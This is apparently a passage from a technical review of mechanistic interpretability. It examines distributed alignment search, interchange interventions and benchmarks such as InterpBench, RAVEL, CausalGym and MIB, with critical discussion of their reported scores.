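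The natural algorithm has two variables, each representing whether one of the pairs matches. DAS found a subspace for them in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, where guessing would give about 50%. The best alignment using whole neurons reached only 73%. In the second layer the IIA was at most 67%, and in the third it was near 50%, presumably because the network had by then combined the two comparisons into its answer. An alternative algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, had an IIA of at most 55%.

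A subspace could pass the test without representing "these two match", since it might hold copies of both objects for a later layer to compare. To check this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair to look for the identity of the first object. They got an IIA of 51%, so the network seems to store the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result on the second task, a language task, which was to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but negation reverses the direction, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing instruments. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences are negated. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer language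 model, to solve the task perfectly and then looked for both variables in it. They again found an IIA of 100%, in the ninth layer.

This time, however, they could split the subspace for entailment into one part for each word, with an IIA of 98%. The subspace apparently stored the two words separately, and a later layer could compute entailment from them. IIA for a variable can therefore be perfect before the network has computed that variable.

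The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Geiger and colleagues measured the equality scores on the pairs they had used to train the rotation and reported the best of three runs for both tasks. They also compared DAS with a brute-force search over groups of neurons, but the nine brute-force scores they give for BERT are identical to the nine for the equality network, which looks like a copying error.

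### Four algorithms for comparing prices

Both of these networks were specialized, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. They gave it the price of an item and asked it to say yes if the price was within a stated range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

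An activation in Alpaca is a list of 4,096 numbers, so trying every possible subspace size *k* would take too long. Wu and colleagues instead learned the size during training, in a version they call Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap, and training gradually pushes each weight toward 0 or 1. Where the search succeeded, a variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

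They compared four algorithms. All four give the right answer for every price, so no test of ordinary answers could favour one over another.

| Algorithm | Variable to find | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
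| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored as one item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last column is important because the baselines differ. The two boundary algorithms beat a random rotation by about 0.4, and the other two by only about 0.1. The first boundary algorithm is a less detailed version of the second, so they are not really alternatives. Alpaca's errors limit these scores to roughly 0.85, although a swap can occasionally correct an error and raise the IIA.

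The low score for bracket identity suggests only that Alpaca doesn't carry the limits forward as a unit to the places where it processes the price. Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, and the limits come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca must hold the limits somewhere, or it could not answer.

The alignments also held when Wu and colleagues changed the inputs without retraining. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.94, and it scored 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. When they added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the highest IIA was 0.83. This check was useful because the same search reached an IIA of up to 0.69 at some positions in a LLaMA model with random weights, which cannot do the task. The IIA of those alignments fell to zero under the same changes.

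### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Nobody knows which algorithm Alpaca uses, so the boundary result can't be checked against it. One solution is to build networks whose mechanism is known in advance. The compiler Tracr can turn a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. But most of these weights are zero, so a method that works on such a network might fail on an ordinary one.

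In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used these compiled networks as high-level models and trained more realistic networks to match them. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They assigned each step of the program to either an attention head (which moves information between token positions) or an MLP (which processes each position separately) in the new network. During training, they performed the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalised any difference in output.

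That method already existed, but it had a flaw. The networks it produced reached 100% IIA, yet swapping activations in components outside the assigned places often changed the output too. IIA scores cannot reveal this because they only measure the effects of interventions on the aligned parts. For example, if the high-level model computes 3x + 2, a network could have one component that passes every swap and two others that also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in output when they swapped the unassigned components. They trained the 16 main networks until each scored 100% on both measures.

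Even so, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not fully describe how these networks work. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They add, however, that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

InterpBench tests circuit finding, in which a method must find which components affect the output and which pass information to which. The method gives a score to each connection, called an edge. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Mueller and colleagues included InterpBench in their benchmark, where the best method reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores. Random scores should average 0.5 over many draws, so the 0.44 gives an idea of the noise.

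An AUROC of 0.81 shows that methods can recover much of a mechanism that is present. Some of the differences between methods may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat one gradient-based method that had matched it in earlier comparisons. Gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to tiny changes, are very small in these networks, possibly because of the training to 100%. Such small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

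None of this tests DAS, which is meant to find what the activations inside a component represent. Circuit-finding methods identify which components matter. In InterpBench, each step of the program corresponds to a whole attention head or MLP, so there is no known subspace for DAS to recover. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks with a known mechanism at the level of subspaces to test this. The two-unit network with the 20-degree rotation has a known subspace, but it is more an illustration than a test.

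### How Llama tracks what a character believes

Later case studies use much larger models and more detailed hypotheses. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it being filled.

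Prakash and colleagues hypothesize that the network labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels of the character and the container together with the drink. To answer a question, it uses the labels of the character and container in the question to retrieve the matching drink's label ("the second drink"), then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each retrieval a lookback.

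The hypothesis predicts that copying activations from one story's run into another's can produce an answer that is wrong for both stories. Suppose the base story has beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". The counterfactual story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and has new drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, "tea". If we copy the activations at the last token from the counterfactual run into the base run, the result should depend on what the network has retrieved by that point. If it has already retrieved the word, the answer should change to "tea". If it has only the label "first drink", it should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer".

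Both effects appeared in Llama-3-70B, at different depths. Copying activations from any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", and copying from layers after 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 pairs tested, an IIA of 100%. Moving an answer from one run to the other could not produce "beer", so the change to "beer" is better evidence than a swap that only reproduces the counterfactual answer.

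Another experiment tested the earlier step by swapping the activations at the characters and containers in the story. The swap alone should not change the answer, because the labels stored with the drinks and the labels in the question both come from those activations and still match each other. But if the activations at the drinks are frozen during the swap, the labels no longer match in the same way, and the network should name the other drink, which it did in layers 20 to 34.

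Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in the 405-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, though there they swapped whole activations without looking for subspaces. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they searched for subspaces using a method related to DAS. This method computes a fixed set of directions from 500 examples and then learns which of them to swap.

They also tried parts of the experiment on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories. The effects appeared at similar depths, with the drink's label (or its equivalent) in layers 33 to 51 instead of 34 to 52. But the subspaces were quite different from those in the simple stories. This makes it harder to say that the network has a single variable for the label. It may have several that play the same role for different kinds of text, in which case a subspace found on one dataset would be little use on another.

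### Chosen tasks and chosen hypotheses

These studies all use tasks that the network does well and that a person can write an algorithm for. Prakash and colleagues had to construct their own stories, because most existing tests of this kind were still difficult for models and lacked suitable counterfactual pairs. They picked three models that answered more than 80% of questions correctly and, as in the addition tests, ran the interventions only on examples that the model got right. Success on such tasks doesn't show how much of a language model's ordinary behaviour is produced by a short algorithm.

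The researchers also chose the hypotheses. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, and that a low IIA would not prove that a structure is absent. The same ambiguity arises with the carry in addition.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined a simpler relative of the belief task, in which a language model retrieves one item from a list of groups, such as which person goes with which food. The nine models studied used three mechanisms, one that finds the answer by the group's position in the list, one that looks it up through the item paired with it, and one that points to it directly. The obvious hypothesis, that the models use only position, is therefore incomplete. Position accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour for groups in the middle of the list.

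A story with two characters has no middle character, so it could not have exposed this problem. Prakash and colleagues, however, repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and report the same mechanism. They could run this test only on stories in which the characters don't see each other's actions, because none of the three models reliably solved the stories in which they do.

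An average IIA can also hide where a hypothesis fails. A score of 80% might mean the algorithm is right for four-fifths of the inputs and wrong for the rest, or that it is slightly wrong everywhere. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases. One of its experiments tests the position hypothesis with interchange interventions between pairs of prompts, drawn from 512 that a model answered correctly. Two prompts are linked in a graph if the swaps between them work perfectly. Tightly linked groups are the inputs on which the hypothesis holds, and researchers can look at what the remaining prompts have in common.

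## RAVEL and CausalGym: isolating one concept without disturbing others

A swap can produce the predicted answer because it copies too much. Suppose a language model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and a researcher replaces all the activations at "Paris" with those from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", those activations carry information about the continent. But the model will probably also answer "Japanese" when asked what people in Paris speak, and "Japan" when asked for the country. The swap replaced all of this information about the city together, so it gives no reason to think that the network stores the continent separately from the city's other attributes.

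A test for a separate concept therefore has to require one change and rule out others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) addresses the related question of how much of a method's success comes from the network and how much from the method's own training.

### Moving Paris to Asia

RAVEL contains five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For cities these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Some prompts ask for an attribute, and others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention the entity.

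To test a feature that supposedly holds the continent, Huang and colleagues run interchange interventions with a prompt about Paris as the base input and a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" as the counterfactual input. They then compare the answers with these requirements:

| Question about Paris | Ordinary answer | Required answer after the swap | Answer if the swap replaces the whole city |
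|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Country | France | France | Japan |

The Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the new value when the prompt asks for the target attribute. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave the correct answer in place when the prompt asks for a different attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The two scores count equally:

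Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Huang and colleagues average this over all attributes of an entity type, and then over the five types.

Only a score above 50% is evidence of isolation, because an intervention that ignores which attribute is the target can do no better than 50% on average. If Paris and Tokyo have different values for an attribute, an answer can match only one of them, so this limit holds however the intervention divides its answers between the two cities. An intervention that changes nothing would score just under 50%, with an Iso near 100% and a Cause near zero.

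The benchmark also assumes a particular high-level model, which Mueller and colleagues later wrote out. It has one variable for each attribute of the city and another for the attribute that the prompt asks about, and it outputs the matching value. The city attributes vary independently, so the model allows Paris to be in France and in Asia. A network might instead store the country and compute the continent from it when needed. Swapping its country variable would then change the continent too, which would lower the Iso score even though the variable was real. A low score can therefore occur because two attributes depend on each other, rather than because the method has failed.

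### The ranking on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods, plus a swap of the whole activation, on the 32-layer model Llama2-7B. They used 2,800 entities for which the model usually answers correctly, and made every swap in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. One version of the test uses entities absent from the method's training data, and the other uses entities from that data in new prompts.

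| Method | How it chooses the feature | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions in which activations vary most, selected by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Sparse learned features, selected by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Subspace whose removal most harms a classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
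| Differential binary masking (DBM) | Set of neurons, trained to cause the intended change | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | As DBM, and also trained to leave other attributes alone | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Subspace, trained to cause the intended change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, and also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The ranking of methods is clear, but the margins over 50% are modest. PCA and SAE features did no better on average than changing nothing. The whole-activation swap scored well below 50%, which implies that at least about a fifth of its answers matched neither entity.

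When changing the continent of cities not seen in training, DAS had a Cause of 86% and an Iso of 67%, while multi-task DAS had a Cause of 69% and an Iso of 92%. Multi-task DAS therefore moved a city like Paris to another continent less often, but it seldom disturbed the language or the country. Across all city attributes, multi-task training raised Iso from 51% to 90% and lowered Cause from 73% to 57%.

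For countries, DAS without this training found a subspace with a Cause of 84% but an Iso of only 30%, so swapping the subspace spoiled the answers about other attributes 70% of the time. A study that measured only the intended change would have missed these errors and could have taken the subspace as good evidence for a country variable.

The combined score can also hide a failure. On new verbs, multi-task DAS scored 49.5%, with an Iso of 90% and a Cause of 9%, so intervening on its features had almost no effect. Ordinary DAS had the opposite problem with the past tense, with a Cause of 92% and an Iso of 12%. Verbs are a hard case because nearly every verb has its own past tense. To pass, a network would have to give "write" the past tense "looked" while keeping "writes" as its present form. A network that derives both forms from the verb's identity can't do that. A later proposal would make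 such cases visible by reporting sensitivity to the intended change separately from invariance to other changes.

The comparison favours the methods at the bottom of the table in two ways. First, multi-task DAS and multi-task DBM train on almost exactly what the benchmark measures. Second, Huang and colleagues selected the SAE features by how well a classifier could use them to predict an attribute, but selected the DBM and DAS features by their effect on the output. The SAE's low score may therefore come partly from a poor choice among its 16,384 features. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which adds changes unrelated to the attribute.

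### Attributes that stay tangled

Some pairs of attributes are much easier to separate than others. Language and continent separate easily, which is why the Paris example is feasible. Country and language are hard to separate even with multi-task training, as are latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a language feature and tested it in new prompts, where it had an Iso of 90% but a Cause of only 20%. The method apparently could not change the language without changing something else, so it changed very little.

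The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the network is the cause. But all five methods look for a set of neurons or a linear subspace at a single token, so they could all miss the same attribute.

Some attributes are entangled partly because their answers overlap. Time zones in RAVEL often begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a swap that changes the continent will often change the time zone too. Isolating one of these two attributes perfectly would require the network to give inconsistent answers.

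Isolation also depends on depth. When changing the country of unseen cities, multi-task DAS caused the intended change fairly often from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked. In the early layers, the features it found did not transfer to new cities. The network may at first represent Paris mainly as a particular name, and only later retrieve facts about it in a form that lets a method change them one at a time.

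### One grammatical feature at a time

CausalGym approaches the problem from the other side. RAVEL takes two entities that differ in many ways and tests whether a method can transfer just one difference. Arora and colleagues instead construct pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect. For example:

- The author near the senators … is
- The authors near the senators … are

Both sentences are grammatical, and they differ only in the number of the subject. The plural "senators" is a distraction in both. If the network tracks the subject's number, then transferring that feature from the second sentence to the first should make "are" more likely than "is".

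The benchmark has 29 tasks of this kind, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier set of tests of whether language models follow English grammar. The tasks cover subject-verb agreement, words such as "any" that need a negative context, and sentences that mislead a reader about their structure, among other things. Arora and colleagues ran them on nine Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

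Each method has to find a single direction in the residual stream, and the intervention changes the activation only along that direction. Arora and colleagues measure the effect by how far the odds move between the two possible next words:

effect = log [ (p(is) / p(are)) before × (p(are) / p(is)) after ].

Suppose "is" starts out eight times as probable as "are", and after the swap "are" is three times as probable as "is". The odds have changed by a factor of 24, so the effect is ln 24, or about 3.2. An intervention that does nothing has an effect of zero. Unlike IIA, this measure registers partial shifts that leave the top answer unchanged. Arora and colleagues find the largest effect across the parts of the sentence at each layer, then average these values over layers.

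DAS had by far the largest effect on this measure. In the largest model its average effect was 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart), 2.91 for the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, and 1.81 for PCA. A random direction had almost no effect.

### The "dog" and "give" control

Unlike the other methods, DAS trains on the network's outputs, which gives it an advantage. To measure how much of DAS's performance this explains, Arora and colleagues paired every real task with a control task that used the same sentences but replaced the correct next words with two arbitrary ones. In the gender task, "John walked because" should lead to "he" and "Jane walked because" to "she". In the control, the targets are "dog" and "give".

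No sensible mechanism in the network connects John with "dog". If a method can still find a direction that swaps "dog" and "give", its success on the real task may be due in large part to the search. Arora and colleagues subtract the effect on the control from the effect on the real task and call the result selectivity.

| Pythia model | DAS effect | Probe effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-in-means selectivity |
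|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

After the subtraction, the large lead disappears. DAS is slightly ahead in the three smallest models, but the probe overtakes it at 160 million parameters and stays ahead. From 1.4 billion parameters, even the simple difference between averages is more selective than DAS. In the largest model, roughly three-quarters of the DAS effect is gone. (Selectivity can be higher than the original effect, as it is for the probe, because a direction may push the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way.)

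DAS may manage the control task because of how it intervenes. It measures how much the two sentences differ along a direction and adds that difference along the same direction. A direction can combine a part that distinguishes John from Jane with a part that favours "dog" over "give", even if the network never connects the two in ordinary use. Larger networks have longer lists of activations, which give the search more directions to combine.

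The problem also appears in a task that uses no arbitrary words. The network has to continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", but with "never" when "The" replaces "No". The smallest Pythia model chose correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swapping its entire activation had an effect of 0.10, so there was almost nothing relevant to transfer. But DAS found a single direction with an effect of 5.50. Subtracting the control reduced this to 1.13, which is still about nine times the figure for the whole-activation swap. The control therefore removes much of the inflation, but probably not all of it.

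Selectivity corrects for how well DAS does on an arbitrary task, so a poor value doesn't prove that a particular DAS direction is wrong. DAS might have found a real feature for grammatical number that the network uses, even though it can also build a direction for "dog" and "give". But the control shows that a large effect is weak evidence for such a feature, because the same search can produce large effects without one.

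The location of an effect seems more reliable than its size. Arora and colleagues followed two tasks through the training of the one-billion-parameter model. In one of them, a "no" at the start of a sentence makes "any" acceptable near the end. In the finished model, information about the "no" passes through "that", then an auxiliary verb, then the main verb. An effect appeared at the main verb by training step 1,000, at the auxiliary by step 2,000 and at "that" by step 3,000. DAS and the probe mostly agreed on which positions mattered. But DAS also found effects in the model before any training, as Wu and colleagues had in a model with random weights.

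RAVEL checks whether changing a feature disturbs other attributes, but it has no control with arbitrary answers. CausalGym has that control, but it does not check whether changing the subject's number also changes, for example, how the network handles tense. A feature could therefore pass either benchmark and fail the other.

### Later use of the two benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in their 2025 benchmark, MIB, and cited both RAVEL and CausalGym as earlier benchmarks with a narrower range. They kept only the cities, with the attributes country, continent and language, and used two newer models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They also balanced the prompts so that half ask for the attribute that the swap targets. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two new featurizers scored higher than DAS on this version with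 Llama-3.1.

RAVEL has also been used for more than ranking methods. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of five tasks for testing whether a network's internal variables can predict when its answers will be correct.

The 2024 scores are mainly of historical interest, since they come from older models and the first versions of several methods. The requirement that a feature should change one concept and leave others alone has held up better than the ranking of methods.

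### What independent control shows about a concept

If swapping activations makes the model place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French, the network has some internal state that controls one fact without controlling the other. This is stronger evidence than reading the continent from the activations. In Llama2-7B, a linear probe at layer 7 identified the continent of 96% of unseen cities. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace that their adversarial probe had found for the continent, the answer changed as intended in only 21% of tests.

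Success on RAVEL shows that attributes can be controlled independently in one trained network. It does not show which concepts would remain separate if the training data changed. For example, a model trained only on texts in which people in every Asian city spoke Japanese and people in every European city spoke French could predict those texts perfectly with a single variable for both continent and language, and might never separate them. Nor does success in one model show that a second model separates the same attributes, and Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison for each new model. CausalGym covers nine models, but they were all trained on the same data in the same order, so similar results across them could reflect that shared training.

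Natural latents have to meet a different standard. Suppose the observables are two long articles about the same randomly chosen city, and each reveals both the continent and the language. The continent alone satisfies redundancy, because either article is enough to recover it. But it fails mediation, because even given the continent, the articles are still related through the language and other shared facts. A natural latent would have to combine all the facts that the articles share, whereas RAVEL gives higher scores to methods that separate them. A network that stored each city as one indivisible code could contain the natural latent, but no method could score much above 50% on RAVEL with that network.

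## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 shared task

RAVEL covers only facts about entities, and CausalGym covers only English grammar. Anyone who proposes a new method can still report results only on the tasks, networks and input pairs that suit it. Mueller and colleagues created MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to fix these choices in advance. One of its two tracks compares circuit-finding methods and includes a network built in the style of InterpBench. The other compares methods for finding a causal variable inside a language model. This second track tests several hypotheses about what language models compute, and the results range from clear success to almost complete failure.

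### Tasks, models and excluded items

The variable track has five tasks. Two are sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and the other from school science exams (the easier part of the ARC dataset). The other three are adding two-digit numbers, recalling facts about the cities in RAVEL, and completing sentences about two people. In one such sentence, Nick and John visit a car dealership, Nick offers someone a nail, and the network has to name John as the recipient.

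The four language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the colour questions and none of the additions correctly, and Mueller and colleagues use it only for the sentences. They use Qwen-2.5 only for the colour questions, and Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 for every task except the sentences.

Each task comes with a high-level model and fixed pairs of base and counterfactual inputs. Fixing the pairs matters because the counterfactual input partly determines what a test measures. If the second sentence about the nail contained a random new name, the test would measure whether the network ranks John above a new name, rather than whether it names the right person.

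Participants train their method on public data. They then upload the featurizer, its inverse and the places in the network where it applies, and a server computes the score on hidden items. This prevents anyone from tuning a method to the test items, but the hidden items come from the same five tasks, so the score doesn't measure whether a method would work on other tasks.

As in the addition example, Mueller and colleagues discard pairs in which the network gets either input wrong, which can remove a lot of data. Llama-3.1 answers 66.5% of the RAVEL prompts correctly, and Gemma-2 answers 70.5% correctly. Gemma-2 gets 65% of the additions right, so if its errors on the two inputs were independent, only about 42% of the pairs would remain. Arad and colleagues say that MIB uses only model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy, but all three of these accuracies are lower.

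Each test set has only 50 colour questions. Qwen-2.5 answers all of them correctly in their ordinary form but only 52% when random letters replace A to D, which leaves about 26 questions for that kind of swap. A difference of two or three points on this task therefore means little.

### The position of the right choice and its letter

For both sets of multiple-choice questions, the high-level model has two steps. It finds the position of the correct choice in the list, and then reads off the letter at that position. These prompts both say that salmon meat is pink and ask for its colour:

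| Prompt | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A. gray | B. black | C. white | D. pink | D |
| Counterfactual | E. gray | Z. black | F. pink | L. white | F |

Swapping the position variable replaces "fourth" with "third", so the high-level model reads the third letter in the base prompt and outputs C. Swapping the letter variable makes it output F. If the swap has no effect, the answer remains D. Like "beer" in the belief study, C is not the ordinary answer to either prompt.

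Mueller and colleagues average scores over three kinds of pair: those where only the position changes, only the letters change, or both change. When only the letters change, swapping the position should leave the answer unchanged. Features with no influence would therefore score about 33% for the position. Features that hold the finished letter would also score about 33%, because they pass only when the position alone changes.

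DAS scores far above this. On the colour questions, its average for the position is 77% in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and 78% in Qwen-2.5, and its best-layer scores are 93%, 91% and 100%, respectively. On the science questions, the averages are 76% and 74%. Sixteen dimensions of the residual stream were enough. In Gemma-2, DAS finds the position in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token of the prompt, as one would expect if the network first locates the right choice and then retrieves its letter.

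The scores for the letter are even higher, but they are weaker evidence. For this variable, DAS swaps half of the residual stream's dimensions, and one of the locations it tries is the token of the correct letter. A swap there in an early layer may just make the network process the prompt's D as an F, before it has computed an answer.

Even a perfect score for the position would leave the harder part of the task unexplained. The high-level model uses a lookup table for the first step, so it doesn't explain how a network recognises that a tiger gets its stripes from its parents. MIB scores each variable separately and doesn't test whether the whole high-level model matches the network.

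### Average and best-layer scores

Mueller and colleagues give each method two scores per variable. At every layer, they take the result from the best of the few token positions they tried. One score is the average of these results over all layers, and the other is the result for the best layer.

A best-layer score can be perfect for a trivial reason. The last token's activation in the last layer determines the network's next word, so copying all of it copies the answer. In Gemma-2, swapping the whole activation scores 100% for the letter at the best layer but averages only 61% across layers. Picking the highest of many results also raises the best-layer score.

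The average has the opposite problem, because a network may not compute the position of the right choice until halfway through, and every method, however good, would then score badly in the early layers. So the average is more useful for comparing methods, while the best layer's score is more relevant to whether a network has the variable at all, provided that it is higher than trivial features could achieve.

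The next table gives both scores for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets. The second column is an estimate, based on the design of the pairs, of how high features can score without isolating the variable.

| Variable (Llama-3.1) | Without isolating it (%) | Whole activation (%) | SAE features (%) | Raw dimensions (%) | DAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, position | 33 | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
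| Colour questions, letter | 33 | 77 (100) | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Science questions, position | 33 | 47 (72) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Science questions, letter | 33 | 68 (100) | 74 (94) | 85 (100) | 88 (99) |
| City, continent | 50 | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| City, language | 50 | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| City, country | 50 | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
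| Addition, carry | 50 | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

### Cities and sentences

For the cities, changing nothing would score about 50%, so the average of 58% for country is only eight points better. Continent is much easier, at 75%. The pattern is the same for Gemma-2, with 75% for continent, 62% for language and 57% for country. This agrees with the earlier RAVEL results for Llama2-7B, where country and language were hard to separate.

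The scores also depend on the counterfactual input, which is a prompt about another attribute in half of the pairs and a Wikipedia sentence that mentions a city in the other half. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the country variable in Gemma-2, DAS scored well with the attribute prompts in layers 18 and 19, but generally lower with the Wikipedia sentences. They consider the Wikipedia sentences the harder test, partly because the counterfactual answer is less likely to match the expected one by accident.

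The sentence task uses a different measure. In the sentence about the nail, GPT-2 Small should prefer "John", and earlier work had found four attention heads that steer it away from "Nick". The hypothesis is that these heads carry two separate signals, one for which name is the subject and one for whether that name came first or second. The high-level model predicts how strongly the network prefers the right name, as a difference in logits (the network's raw scores for possible next words):

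preference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal.

Each signal is normally 1, or −1 if the swap reverses it. The prediction is 2.8 with no swap, 1.3 if only the name signal is reversed, and −1.2 if only the position signal is reversed. Mueller and colleagues fitted the three numbers to the network's behaviour on their own data.

The score is the mean squared error of the prediction, so lower is better. DAS gets 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best alignment to whole heads. The paper presents this as evidence that the two signals can be separated. But an error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, and reversing the name signal should change the preference by only 1.5. Some of the error must come from ordinary differences between sentences, which the high-level model ignores, but the evidence for a separate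 name variable is still modest.

### Sparse autoencoders and raw dimensions

If an SAE had features for "third choice" or "Asia", choosing the right ones should make it easy to swap those variables. MIB tests this by comparing SAE features with the individual numbers in the activation vector (its raw dimensions).

This comparison is fairer to SAEs than the original one in RAVEL, where Huang and colleagues chose the features with a classifier. Mueller and colleagues use DBM on both sides of the comparison, training it to learn which entries to swap with the high-level model's answers as labels. They also keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so imperfect reconstruction should no longer lower the score.

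SAE features still do no better than the raw dimensions. In all 16 combinations of model and variable with scores for both, SAE features have the lower average, by 1 to 14 points. In the best layer, they score lower in 13 combinations and one point higher in the other three. PCA generally doesn't improve on the raw dimensions either, and it does especially badly on the colour questions, probably because about 100 training questions are too few for it.

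This result concerns two public collections of SAEs, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and variables that a researcher had already named. A variable might be spread over many SAE features, and it is hard to pick the right ones from a very large set using few examples. Mueller and colleagues didn't search the settings of any method exhaustively. Researchers also use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has proposed, which MIB doesn't test. But if these features were close to the variables in the high-level models, they should sometimes have beaten the raw dimensions by more than a point.

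DAS has the highest average in 17 of 18 combinations, all except the carry in Gemma-2. Part of this lead is built in, because DAS trains its directions to maximise agreement with the high-level model after a swap, which is what the benchmark measures. The SAE learned its features before anyone chose a variable, so the labels could only help to select among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the DAS scores as a target for unsupervised methods rather than as a fair comparison.

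The comparison between DAS and DBM on raw dimensions is fairer, since both use the same labels. Mueller and colleagues conclude from DAS's lead that directions are generally better units than single dimensions. But DAS also has far more freedom, and this track has no control like CausalGym's with "dog" and "give" to measure how much of the lead comes from that freedom.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

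In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task in which researchers competed on MIB. Only one team entered the variable track, with two methods that extend DAS. Both add a non-linear step to the training. The "orthogonal" method passes the features through a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The "non-linear" method passes them through a small neural network as well, which it uses only during training. Arad and colleagues report these scores:

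| Model and variable | DAS (%) | Orthogonal (%) | Non-linear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama-3.1, position of choice | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| Llama-3.1, letter of choice | 94 (100) | not entered | 95 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5, position of choice | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
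| Qwen-2.5, letter of choice | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
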